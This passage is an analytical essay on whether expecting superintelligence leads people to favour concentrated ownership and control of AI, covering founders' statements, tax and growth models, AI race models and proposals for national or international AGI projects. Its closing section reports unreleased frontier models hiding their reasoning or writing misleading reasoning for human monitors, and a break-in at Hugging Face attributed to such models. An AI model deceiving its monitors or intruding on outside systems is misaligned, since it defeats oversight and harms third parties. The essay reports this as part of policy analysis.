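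Good intentions can't keep control of a superintelligence separate from the income it produces forever. If seven people controlled one, they might stop paying dividends to everyone else, and perhaps nobody could make them resume. Someone who expects superintelligence and worries about this has a reason to oppose control by a few people as well as ownership by a few.

### What believers have proposed

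Statements by people who expect very powerful AI are enough to test the bold version of the claim. Several of them lead companies that would profit from concentration. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that AI would shift power from labour to capital and leave most people worse off unless policy changed. He proposed taxing large companies and land to finance a national fund that would pay every adult citizen in cash and shares. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic worried that extreme fortunes could undermine democracy. He supported progressive taxation, perhaps aimed at AI companies in particular.

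In their series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue for distributing AI itself widely. They fear that powerful institutions will stop investing in people who are no longer needed, and they recommend technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, so that the systems would have something to lose from a conflict with humans. If AI systems then became very productive, they might come to own much of the economy, so this position doesn't fit on a scale from few human owners to many.

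Elon Musk treats income and control differently. He has repeated the warning that AI could create a permanent underclass and make something like a basic income necessary, according to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*. But in January 2024 he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of the votes. That share would give him strong influence over the company, though he added that others should still be able to overrule him.

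Andreessen rejects the prediction. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) cites Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only a small share of the value they create, and argues that free markets will pass the rest on to everyone. He also opposes a basic income because he thinks people need to be useful. He is the least troubled of this group by large private fortunes because he thinks the public will gain from them, not because he thinks the public should own less.

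| Who | Predicts concentrated ownership? | Favours it? | Proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Patel | Yes, without a steep tax on capital | Don't say what distribution is best | Progressive taxes on capital and large inheritances |
| Bostrom | Expects ownership of AGI to be very unequal | Accepts it | AI companies that sell shares worldwide |
| Drago and Laine | Yes, by default | No | Spreading AI and strengthening democracy |
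| Salib and Goldstein | Not their subject | Don't say | Property rights for AI systems |
| Altman | Yes, unless policy changes | No | A national fund that pays out cash and shares |
| Amodei | Yes, as a serious risk | No | Progressive taxation |
| Musk | Expects many people to depend on payments | Wants a large block of votes for himself | A basic income |
| Andreessen | No | Defends whatever free markets produce | Free markets and no basic income |

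Nobody in the table says they would turn down wide ownership if it came with the same growth and safety. The bold version of the convergence claim is therefore false, or at least it doesn't describe what these people say in public. Their private views may differ, since a founder who wanted to own the economy would have good reasons not to say so publicly.

Founders' handling of their own companies is better evidence, and it is less reassuring about control. Amodei supports taxes on fortunes like his own, yet he and Anthropic's other founders keep a majority of the general votes through their special share. Like Musk's demand at Tesla, this fits a preference for sharing the money while keeping the votes. It could also reflect a sincere belief that outside shareholders would push the company to be reckless, and the share structure is consistent with either explanation.

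Other people who expect superintelligence object even to concentrated control. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), also on Windows on Theory, lists catastrophic misuse among the main ways AI could go badly wrong, but it opposes plans that reduce competition between AI providers or reserve advanced AI for "the blessed few". It accepts safety restrictions only if they are narrow and address measurable risks.

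Buterin is frightened of superintelligence but refuses to trust one major power with it, so he has tried to design a safety measure that needs no privileged group. Bitcoinist reported that he proposed a system that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. It could not authorise one device without authorising all the rest, so nobody could exempt themselves. Buterin conceded that it would be very hard to persuade the world to adopt this.

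### People who want owners to rule

Some writers openly want owners in charge. The best known is Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who began blogging under the name Mencius Moldbug in 2007. Yarvin proposed running a state as a company that owns a country. Investors would trade its shares and elect a board, which would hire and fire the managers. Residents would be customers who had no vote but could move to a competing state if they disliked the service.

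The share structure itself does not require few owners, since a state could give each resident one share. Yarvin's version tends towards few owners because he wanted to hand out the first shares according to the power people already had, without asking who ought to have it.

Yarvin's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. He published it years before modern chatbots, and it starts from the claim that democracies govern badly because nobody has a clear stake in governing them well. If anything, full automation would remove his best reason for expecting a state's owners to treat residents decently. Suppose a resident pays $20,000 a year in tax and costs the state $12,000 in services. The owners make $8,000 a year from the resident, so they have a reason to keep the streets safe and the taxes tolerable. If machines do all the work and the resident has no other income, the tax falls to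 zero while the services still cost $12,000. The owners would now gain if the resident left, and a competing state would have no reason to let the resident in.

Yarvin also worried that a state's managers or soldiers could ignore the shareholders, and imagined cryptographic locks on weapons to prevent it. Automation might help, since robots that obey only the board would serve the same purpose. With superintelligence, the owners would therefore be more secure and the residents would have less to offer them. Someone who already wanted owners to rule might welcome this, but it would give nobody else a reason to support owner rule.

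Expecting superintelligence seems to make more conventional supporters of free markets uncomfortable. Dean Ball, who wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, says he opposes almost all AI regulation but has argued for guardrails against catastrophic risks. The idea that AI could take over core functions of the state intrigues him as a classical liberal and frightens him as a conservative.

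Compact uses Ball's remarks to describe a dilemma for classical liberals, who defend private enterprise partly because they fear an all-powerful state. Many people in the AI industry think they may be building the basis for what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. If so, leaving the companies alone could produce what classical liberals fear. Ball replied that he doesn't expect a singleton and that the Industrial Revolution is a better comparison. It also remade the world in ways that people hadn't chosen, and it turned out well in the end. Still, the prospect of superintelligence has made at least one free-market thinker more open to regulation.

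### What surveys can and can't tell us

The most relevant study of technology founders came out in 2019, before the current AI boom. The political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Gregory Ferenstein surveyed more than 600 American technology entrepreneurs. The study's four surveys also covered campaign donors, so the researchers could compare the founders with other wealthy and politically active people.

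The founders supported redistribution, including higher taxes on the rich, about as much as Democrats did, but like Republicans, they disliked regulation of business. So they would let companies grow with few restraints and then tax the winners. That is compatible with a few people owning most of the capital, as long as the state shares out the income. It also looks a lot like what Altman proposed two years later. However, the study wasn't about AI, and the founders' politics may have changed since.

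We know more about what AI researchers fear than about what they want. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. About 71% thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted about AI worsening inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals. This makes it unlikely that researchers generally favour concentrated ownership. But those who expect superhuman machines soon might be less concerned than the others, and the overall figure would not show it.

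Buterin ran some informal polls that address the question more directly. He asked people on three platforms whether they would rather see a single group monopolise highly advanced AI with a decade's head start or see the technology delayed by a decade for everyone. The monopolist was a corporation, a government or a multinational body. A majority preferred the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

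Buterin's followers are not a random sample, and people who like cryptocurrency tend to distrust central authority. The polls were also small, and they were about a monopoly on the technology, not shares in it. At most, they are evidence against the idea that people who take advanced AI seriously readily accept central control.

None of this evidence tests the convergence claim directly. A proper survey would ask the same people how likely they think superintelligence is and how they would divide its ownership if every division were equally safe and productive. It would also have to ask separately who should get the votes and who should get the profits, since someone like Musk might answer those questions very differently.

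### Money, selection and trust

Even if people who expect superintelligence turned out to favour concentrated ownership more than other people do, that expectation might not be the cause. Some of them, such as Anthropic's founders, own large stakes in AI companies, and this probably affects how they think about property.

People acting out of self-interest rarely feel that they are. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that people who build AI won't believe a story in which they are the villains, and find it much easier to believe that somebody else's AI is dangerous and their own is good. His example was OpenAI, whose founders originally wanted to keep Google from controlling the future of AI. O'Sullivan describes the same reasoning in competition with China and with other companies, where every developer justifies its speed by pointing to someone less careful. Someone who reasons this way ends up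 favouring concentration in one party's hands but may still be horrified by it in anyone else's, which makes them a poor example of people converging on a shared ideal.

Expecting superintelligence and favouring a few owners could also seem linked only because of who joins AI companies. Suppose 500 people expect superintelligence, and 100 of them favour a few owners. If 40 of those 100 join AI companies, and 40 of the other 400 do, then half of the believers in the industry will favour concentrated ownership, compared with a fifth of all believers. Someone who only meets people from AI companies would conclude that the two views go together.

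Something similar may happen in public debate. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI, and quotes OpenAI's Joshua Achiam, who complained that all the interesting discussion of humanity's long-range future was happening on the right. If so, people who talk most about superintelligence will be more comfortable with private fortunes than the public is, simply because many people who dislike such fortunes aren't taking part. Socialists who took superintelligence seriously would presumably want to nationalise it.

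Money also influences who takes part. Loi and colleagues report that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $336 million to AI safety research, and they trace links between effective altruist funders and staff working on AI policy in the US Senate. Funding on that scale helps explain why people in these circles have similar views about what matters, but it isn't evidence that they agree about ownership, which most AI safety research doesn't address.

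Trust in authority may matter more than any belief about AI. In the interview, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8% or 9%, and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put it at around 10%. Yet Wiblin thought central control might be acceptable given the risks, while Buterin found it deeply frightening. Wiblin suspected that his view had a lot to do with growing up in Australia, where the authorities made mistakes but were broadly benevolent, and Buterin pointed out that he came from Russia.

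Two people are a tiny sample, but they show that the same forecast can lead to different conclusions about power. Wiblin also denied that those who favour central control had wanted it all along. He said that nobody he knew was hoping for it, and that its supporters thought every alternative was unstable.

### Taking AI seriously without expecting superintelligence

The claim that people who expect superintelligence converge on favouring a few owners needs a comparison group. People who dismiss AI as a fad are a poor one, because they have little reason to think about who will own an automated economy. A better group would be people who expect AI to transform society but doubt that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle.

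Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They place people on two axes, according to how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Someone who takes the potential seriously but not the bottlenecks thinks superintelligence will remake the world more or less by itself, a view they attribute to many chief executives of AI companies. They take both seriously themselves. They call AI a transformative technology, but expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in what AI can do.

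This has been a consistent theme of Narayanan and Kapoor's work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compared AI with electricity and the internet, and objected to treating it like a separate species. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were starting a research organisation to study, among other things, whether AI could improve itself repeatedly. So they don't rule out very rapid progress, but their advice doesn't depend on it.

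Their view weakens almost every step in the reasoning that leads to a few owners. If organisations have to change before AI becomes useful, the people who know how to change them stay valuable, and labour keeps some of its income. A developer with a better model may have to wait years for customers to adapt, which gives rivals time to catch up. Wide access is also less dangerous if society can protect itself in other ways. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences beyond making AI systems safe, and think that society's resilience is the most neglected of them.

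Their four stated theses don't mention who should own AI companies. Someone who agrees with all four could want to nationalise the companies, distribute their shares worldwide or leave their ownership as it is. But they would not have to rush that choice on the assumption that whoever is ahead when superintelligence arrives will own everything afterwards.

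## Is concentrated ownership more efficient?

Someone who neither trusts AI founders nor fears wide access to superintelligence could still favour a few owners because they think this would make the economy richer. Economists call an arrangement efficient if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. By that standard, an economy in which one person owns everything can be efficient, so even a sound argument from efficiency would not establish who should get the income.

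### Do bigger investors get more out of capital?

Trammell and Patel state the case for concentration in a note they added to their essay in January 2026, though they don't say which distribution of capital is best. If a dollar earns more in a large portfolio than in a small one, spreading capital over many small portfolios wastes some of it. Small savers would hand their money to a few large investors in return for a proportional share of the profits, if such deals cost nothing to make and enforce.

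Suppose 100 people have $1 million each, and proper research into investments costs $20,000 a year. If each person pays for it separately, the group spends $2 million a year, or 2% of its wealth. A single investor with $100 million spends $20,000 a year, or 0.02%. Pooling the money saves $1.98 million a year, whether all 100 people keep equal claims on the pool or one of them owns everything.

So the argument supports pooled management, but not unequal claims on the income. Trammell and Patel recognise this, writing that if we didn't want private property to spread power, "we might as well go fully communist", give the state all capital and share the income equally. They add that the state would not have to plan production centrally, because AI entrepreneurs could compete using its capital.

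Richer investors earn higher returns, though the reason is less clear. In *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020) used 12 years of tax records covering the population of Norway. They found that returns rose with wealth and differed between people even within narrow asset classes. In an earlier version, they attributed the lasting differences partly to risk and the size of people's holdings, and partly to financial knowledge and entrepreneurial talent.

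Swedish data suggest that rich households earn higher returns mainly because they take more risk. In a 2015 draft of *Rich Pickings?*, Bach, Calvet and Sodini reported that the richest 1% of households earned about 4 percentage points a year more on their financial wealth than the median household. Most of this was compensation for systematic risk, the risk of the whole market falling, which investors can't remove by spreading their money around. Skill and inside knowledge added only a little. In the version published in 2020, Bach and colleagues also identified systematic risk as the main determinant of expected returns. Higher returns from taking more risk aren't an economy of scale. If a cautious saver's money moved to a bolder investor, it would earn more on average but lose more in bad years.

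American university endowments show a gap of about the same size. Those with more than $5 billion earned 8.5% a year over 25 years, while those with less than $50 million earned 4.5%, according to Institutional Investor's *Performance of Small and Large Endowments Once Again Diverge*. At those rates, a dollar grows to $7.70 in the large fund and $3.00 in the small one. These averages don't separate good research from risk or access to private deals, which can raise an endowment's returns without raising output. If a large endowment buys into a promising company that would have found the money elsewhere, the endowment gains instead of another investor, but the company produces the same amount. Output rises only if the endowment finds better projects than other investors would have.

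Norway's public wealth fund comes close to combining pooled management with equal claims. It belongs to the Norwegian people and one organisation manages it, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Annual Report 2025*. Its size makes it very cheap to run. Internal management costs were 2.3 basis points in 2025, or $23 for every $100,000, according to the manager's *Strategy 25 close out report*. The fund had $2.2 trillion in assets and held an average of 1.5% of every listed company in the world, according to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund earned $247b in 2025 driven by tech, financial stocks* (2026). It earned 15.1% in 2025, slightly less than its benchmark index, so its size evidently doesn't guarantee that it beats the market.

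A better argument for unequal claims is that people look after their own money more carefully than other people's. A hired manager who makes a bad investment loses mostly somebody else's savings. But a manager needs only a meaningful stake in the fund to care about the result. And Trammell and Patel assume that AI advisers will make the investment decisions in an automated economy. If they are right, an owner's personal attention adds little.

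Too much pooling can also be inefficient. When there are many investors, an inventor whom one of them rejects can ask another. In *Liberalism Forever*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that workers and consumers know things they can't easily put into words, and that prices reveal this knowledge by making people choose. They doubt that even very capable AI planners could replace that process. They are defending markets against central planning, but a single family that owned all the capital would also be a central planner unless it made its companies compete.

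### How much does redistribution slow growth?

When growth is driven by capital, an economy grows only as fast as people add capital. Moving income from savers to spenders therefore slows growth more than it does today.

Suppose machines produce output worth 30% of the capital stock each year, their owners invest half their income, and 5% of the capital wears out. Investment adds 15% to the capital stock and wear removes 5%, so the economy grows by 10% a year. Now suppose the government takes a third of all income and gives it to people who spend all of it. The owners keep income worth 20% of the capital stock and still invest half, so investment adds only 10% and growth falls to 5%. After 20 years the economy is 2.7 times its original size, compared with 6.7 times without the tax.

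The same tax reduces output less when labour-saving technology drives growth. In a textbook economy, the capital share is one third and technology makes workers 2% more productive each year. If a tax cuts the invested fraction of output by a third, growth slows for a while and machines become scarcer relative to workers. Each machine then produces more, which eventually stops the decline. Output ends up about 18% lower than without the tax, but it grows by 2% a year again. In the automated economy, output is already 61% lower after 20 years, and the gap keeps widening.

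People without capital still have reason to support the tax, because in the first year it gives them goods worth 10% of the capital stock instead of nothing. But they may not want the highest possible rate. If the tax were half as high, they would start with half as much, but growth would be 7.5%, and after about 29 years they would be receiving more than under the higher tax.

Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, thinks economists worry too much about this cost. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he argues that a little less investment hardly matters if AI has already made everything abundant and people are still in charge. Taxing the owners might also make the system seem more legitimate, which could be worth far more than the lost output. This is persuasive for an economy that is already very rich, but less so for one that is still becoming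 rich, since cutting growth from 10% to 5% means that output takes 14 years to double instead of seven.

In the example, growth falls because the recipients spend everything, not because ownership is wider. If they saved half the money, as the owners do, investment would stay the same and the economy would still grow by 10%. A government could get the same result by investing half the revenue and paying out the rest. Trammell and Patel accept that subsidising saving by the poor could offset some of the damage, but they still expect continual redistribution to slow growth if the wealth of the rich tends to grow faster than everyone else's.

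Faster growth is also not always better. The economy would grow fastest if its owners never spent anything, but then nobody, including the owners, would consume what the machines made.

A flat tax on consumption avoids much of the conflict. A tax on income from capital reduces the reward for waiting. If the return is 10%, a person who gives up $100 of goods today can have $110 of goods next year, but only $105 if the government takes half the return. Suppose the government instead taxes consumption at 200%, which triples every price in both years. Giving up goods with a pre-tax price of $100 then saves $300, which grows to $330 and buys goods with a pre-tax price of $110, so the reward for waiting is still 10%.

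If the owners therefore go on saving half their income, the consumption tax can give other people as much in the first year as the income tax did without slowing growth. The first four rows below show amounts in the first year for every 100 units of capital:

| | No tax | Income tax of one third | Consumption tax of 200% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Investment | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Goods for owners | 15 | 10 | 5 |
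| Goods for everyone else | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Growth per year | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Size of economy after 20 years | 6.7 times | 2.7 times | 6.7 times |

The owners pay the whole consumption tax out of what they would have spent on themselves. After 20 years, everyone else gets about two and a half times as much as they would under the income tax.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood prove a more general version of this result. In an economy without labour, a constant consumption tax works like a one-off levy on the capital people start with. As the tax rate rises without limit, everyone's consumption approaches equality, while owners still have the right incentive to invest.

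In practice, people would respond to a very high consumption tax by evading it, buying on the black market or making more things at home. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a rate of about 37.5% would be enough to replace all current US taxes, so 200% is extreme. They find that a government that can't raise the consumption tax far enough should also tax capital income to some extent and accept slower growth.

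A consumption tax also collects little from owners who hardly spend. Korinek and Lockwood consider an extreme case in which an AI system owns all the capital and none of its spending benefits people or can be taxed. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate on its capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%. If that capital would otherwise grow by 20% a year, the tax would reduce its growth to about 15%. People should accept the slower growth because they gain nothing from growth that never reaches them.

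Even a successful consumption tax would leave capital with its current owners. Trammell and Patel expect ownership to become completely concentrated in the long run under a flat consumption tax, if investing has economies of scale. The growth argument is therefore a reason to be careful about taxing capital, but it doesn't justify letting owners consume more than everyone else. Someone who objects to concentrated ownership because of the power it brings will need a different tax and may have to accept slower growth.

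### Does expensive AI need giant firms and fortunes?

Training a leading AI model is expensive, but the developer can then quickly run copies on whatever hardware is available. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect this to produce natural monopolies, which are markets that one firm can serve more cheaply than several.

Suppose training a model costs $10 billion, each unit of service then costs $1, and customers want 10 billion units. One firm can supply them at an average cost of $2 per unit. If five firms each train a model and serve a fifth of the market, the average cost is $6, because they pay for training five times.

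The single firm won't necessarily charge $2, though. Suppose it could sell 10 billion units at $2 or 5 billion at $8. It would only break even at $2, but at $8 it would take in $40 billion, spend $15 billion and keep $25 billion, so it would charge $8. Much of the advantage of having one firm would then be lost, because customers would go without 5 billion units that are worth more to them than the $1 each would cost to supply.

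A monopolist also has less reason to improve. Goldstein and Salib stress that competitive markets reward firms that innovate and replace those that stagnate. Five training runs may duplicate a lot of work, but each is a chance to find a better method. We can't say whether the extra runs are worth the cost without knowing how different their methods would be.

A natural monopoly is a reason to have few firms, but those firms can still have many owners. Anthropic's public offering showed that even very expensive AI doesn't have to rely on a handful of rich backers. Bostrom's proposal for worldwide share ownership, as Trammell and Patel describe it, would go much further. The leading AI countries would merge their efforts into a few huge companies, or even one, that would sell shares publicly and be regulated like utilities.

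Market power over AI models might also be temporary. In Growiec and colleagues' economic model, AI software may earn a large share of income at first, but that share later shrinks towards zero. Once software is plentiful, chips and robots limit production, and their owners collect nearly all the income. This assumes that each input is paid roughly what it contributes to output. A company that controlled the only usable AI model might be able to charge more than that for much longer.

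Large firms could be efficient without large rewards for their owners. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the normal return on an investment, which is just enough to persuade people to make it, from rents, which are any return above that. A government can tax rents heavily without discouraging investment, because people would have invested without them.

Once a project has succeeded, it is hard to tell a windfall from a return that compensates investors for risk. Suppose an AI project costs $10 billion and has a one in ten chance of earning $100 billion. On average it only breaks even, but if it succeeds it looks like a $90 billion windfall. A government that took half the profit from successful projects and ignored the losses from failed ones would stop people from investing in such projects.

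The state could solve this by sharing the losses as well. It could pay $5 billion of the cost in return for half the proceeds, so the investor would risk $5 billion for a one-in-ten chance of $50 billion. The chance of success and the payoff per dollar risked would be the same as before. Korinek and Lockwood describe a tax of this kind but warn that governments find it hard to treat gains and losses equally.

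Rewards for human effort lose their purpose once machines do the inventing. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation makes redistribution easier in this respect, because society no longer has to let people keep large fortunes to encourage hard work and entrepreneurship. Somebody still has to pay for the machines and electricity, so investors need a normal return. But a founder's heirs don't invent anything, and giving them more money won't lead to more inventions. If AI systems have goals of their own and need incentives, as Goldstein and Salib think they may, the reward has to go to those systems rather than their owners.

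The harder case is the period before full automation, when people are still deciding whether to build the machines. If investors expect the government to confiscate their gains as soon as the machines work, they will invest less now. Korinek and Lockwood raise a version of this problem with one-off levies on existing capital: governments are tempted to promise never to impose them and then do so anyway. This is a good reason for governments to announce taxes early and keep to them. But they don't need to promise investors all the gains, since on Nordhaus's estimate past innovators kept very little of the value they created and still innovated.

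### Does trade undo an unequal start?

Goldstein and Salib think worries about who owns things first are overblown. They are responding to the philosophers Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who fear that whoever reaches the resources of space first will keep them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib compare this fear with Marx's predictions about industrial capitalism. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today.

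They explain this by arguing that trade moves resources to the people who can use them best. An owner of oil has no monopoly on new ways to use it, and holding out for a better price encourages others to invent substitutes. If a firm still becomes too powerful, a democracy can break it up, as the US did with Standard Oil.

This argument works well for companies and particular resources, but less well for wealth. If a family sells an oil field for its market price of $1 billion, somebody else controls the oil, but the family still has $1 billion. Likewise, when a company is broken up, its shareholders still own the pieces. Standard Oil's disappearance is therefore little evidence of whether its owners' fortunes would have lasted if they had reinvested them well.

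Industrial capitalism spread its gains widely because people without capital could still sell their labour. Under full automation, people without capital have little to trade, so trade can make the economy more efficient without giving them anything.

Goldstein and Salib offer comparative advantage as a possible answer. Even if AI is better than people at everything, it may make sense to leave some jobs to people so that the AI can do something more valuable. Suppose chips are scarce, and an hour of an AI system's time is worth $1,000 in medical research. If a person can do a job that would take the system an hour, an employer might pay them nearly $1,000 for it.

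Comparative advantage protects wages only while AI time is scarce. As companies build more chips, an AI system's next best use becomes less valuable, so the highest wage worth paying a person falls too. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this, and add that wages also fall if AI and people compete for the same scarce resources, such as energy. Full automation, as Trammell and Patel define it, includes abundant capital, so comparative advantage helps workers less under full automation than during the transition to it.

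People who own some capital can still gain from trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that trade might end if everyone wanted as many resources as possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that specialisation and new inventions would still make the total larger. Suppose one civilisation owns 90 units of resources and another owns 10, and cooperation produces an extra 20. If they split the gain equally, the smaller one's share of the total rises from 10% to about 17%. If they split it in proportion to what they own, its share stays at 10%. In both cases, a third party with no resources to contribute receives none of the gain.

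*Liberalism Forever* contains much the same concession. Goldstein and Salib discuss a future in which AI makes bargaining almost free, and say the remaining question of allocation is largely "who starts with what". They rely on democratic governments to tax and redistribute when markets leave people too unequal. They also do not defend extreme concentration as efficient. They think collective ownership weakens the incentive to use resources well and very fragmented ownership makes deals hard to reach, and they favour dividing resources into medium-sized holdings.

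## Would fewer owners make superintelligence safer?

Someone who sees no economic benefit in concentrated ownership might still accept it to prevent a catastrophe. If superintelligence could escape human control or help someone make a plague, it may seem wise to let as few organisations as possible build it. A developer with no close rivals can spend months on testing. With fewer developers, spies have fewer computer networks to break into, and there are fewer chances for something to go wrong. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 23%.

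These are all reasons to have few developers, but even a single developer could have a billion shareholders. The safety argument supports having few owners only if wide ownership would make developers more reckless or harder to control.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the argument about racing as a mathematical model. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

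A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it d/n. Teams cut their precautions until the gain equals the cost, which happens when

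s = µ / (e × n)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n. With µ and e both at 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. A team with many rivals probably won't win at its current safety level, so it has less to lose by lowering that level.

Surprisingly, the teams take more risks when they know more. A team that knows it is weak will gamble to catch up. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team only has to stay ahead of the runner-up, so its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the risk of disaster when e is 1:

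| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 4 | Five teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

The risk is lower when µ is 4 because skill matters more than cutting corners. More teams can even lower the risk if µ is very high. When µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is about 0.5% with five teams and about 1.3% with two. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

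Reducing enmity can work as well as reducing the number of teams. If µ is 1 and no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 80% to 60% for five teams and from 50% to zero for two. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

Wider ownership might reduce enmity too. If the people running each team owned shares in all the others, they would lose less when a rival won. Index fund savers are already in that position, and so to some extent is Google, which develops its own AI and owns about 13% of Anthropic. But savers don't run AI companies, and Google's stake hasn't stopped it from competing. We can conclude at most that the race model gives no reason to prefer having few owners.

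### What the race model leaves out

Nobody has measured µ or e for real AI companies, so the percentages aren't forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out how teams react to one another over time and differences in how much particular teams dislike each other.

A bigger simplification is the assumption that full precautions remove all risk. This makes a team without rivals perfectly safe, but a real monopolist might not know how to control a superintelligence, however much time it had. It could also hurry for reasons other than competition. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) points out that people who care a lot about their own survival may want superintelligence soon enough for it to cure ageing before they die.

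The race model also has no regulator, and it assumes that safety only slows a team down. Readers raised both points in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, where one argued that teams may need some safety for their AI to work at all. Suppose a regulator can enforce a minimum safety level of 0.9, µ and e are 1, and no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Every team would then choose 0.9, and the risk would be 10% whether there were two teams or fifty. Without a regulator, merging five teams into two would only reduce the risk from 80% to 50%.

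Finally, Armstrong and colleagues don't consider what the winner does with the AI. Their race model counts an AI that works as intended as a success, even if its owner uses it to rule everyone else.

### Protecting one country's lead

In the version where capabilities are public, a bigger lead allows the strongest team to be more careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument about countries in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He thought the United States needed a comfortable lead over China to have time to make superintelligence safe. A two-year lead would let a country stop for six months to fix a problem and still be ahead, which a two-month lead would not. Aschenbrenner also wanted American AI companies to guard their secrets much better, and he expected the government to eventually run a national effort, which he called "The Project".

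Bostrom and colleagues had already suggested that it might be worth preferring paths that give one actor a decisive advantage. If competition became too dangerous, that actor could stabilise the world, for example by taking control of a technology that would let anyone cause mass destruction.

One national project wouldn't necessarily increase the American lead. According to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), pooling computing power might speed up the US, but China could respond by doing the same, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might be less inventive. If the government had set it up to beat China, politicians would find it hard to pause development when it was most important to do so.

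The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government, but it would be a more attractive target. If it grew very large, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small companies combined. Competition can make companies safer, because each tries to look more responsible than its rivals and has a reason to expose their mistakes.

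In an analysis for Forethought, two researchers tentatively conclude that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good because of the power it would concentrate. Their conclusion depends partly on a fairly optimistic view of AI itself. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing the wrong goals below 10%, and acknowledge that many people put it higher. Someone who put it at 50% might reasonably accept much more concentration in return for a little more caution.

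Another objection is that it may not matter much which country wins. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that whoever controls a superintelligence can defeat any opposition, so even one built by a democracy would lead by default to a global dictatorship. If the head of an American military research programme decided to seize power, the constitution would do little to stop them unless somebody could still enforce it.

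A coalition of countries might gain time without giving one government complete control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project led by democracies with at least a temporary monopoly on AGI. The US would have 52% of the votes, but major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members. If possible, each founding member would hold part of the encrypted AI model and have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The proposal is tentative, and its author worries that the project could be slow, badly run or too powerful.

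### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

By late 2026, many employees of AI companies no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The report relied on more than two dozen sources, who said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for human monitors.

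Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, in which case the public might get only products built with them, such as tools for scientific research or office work.

OpenAI said new safety requirements could delay its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company might slow down or hold back, even against its own interests, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The point about internal models is correct. Unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so they harmed an outside organisation before any customer could use them.

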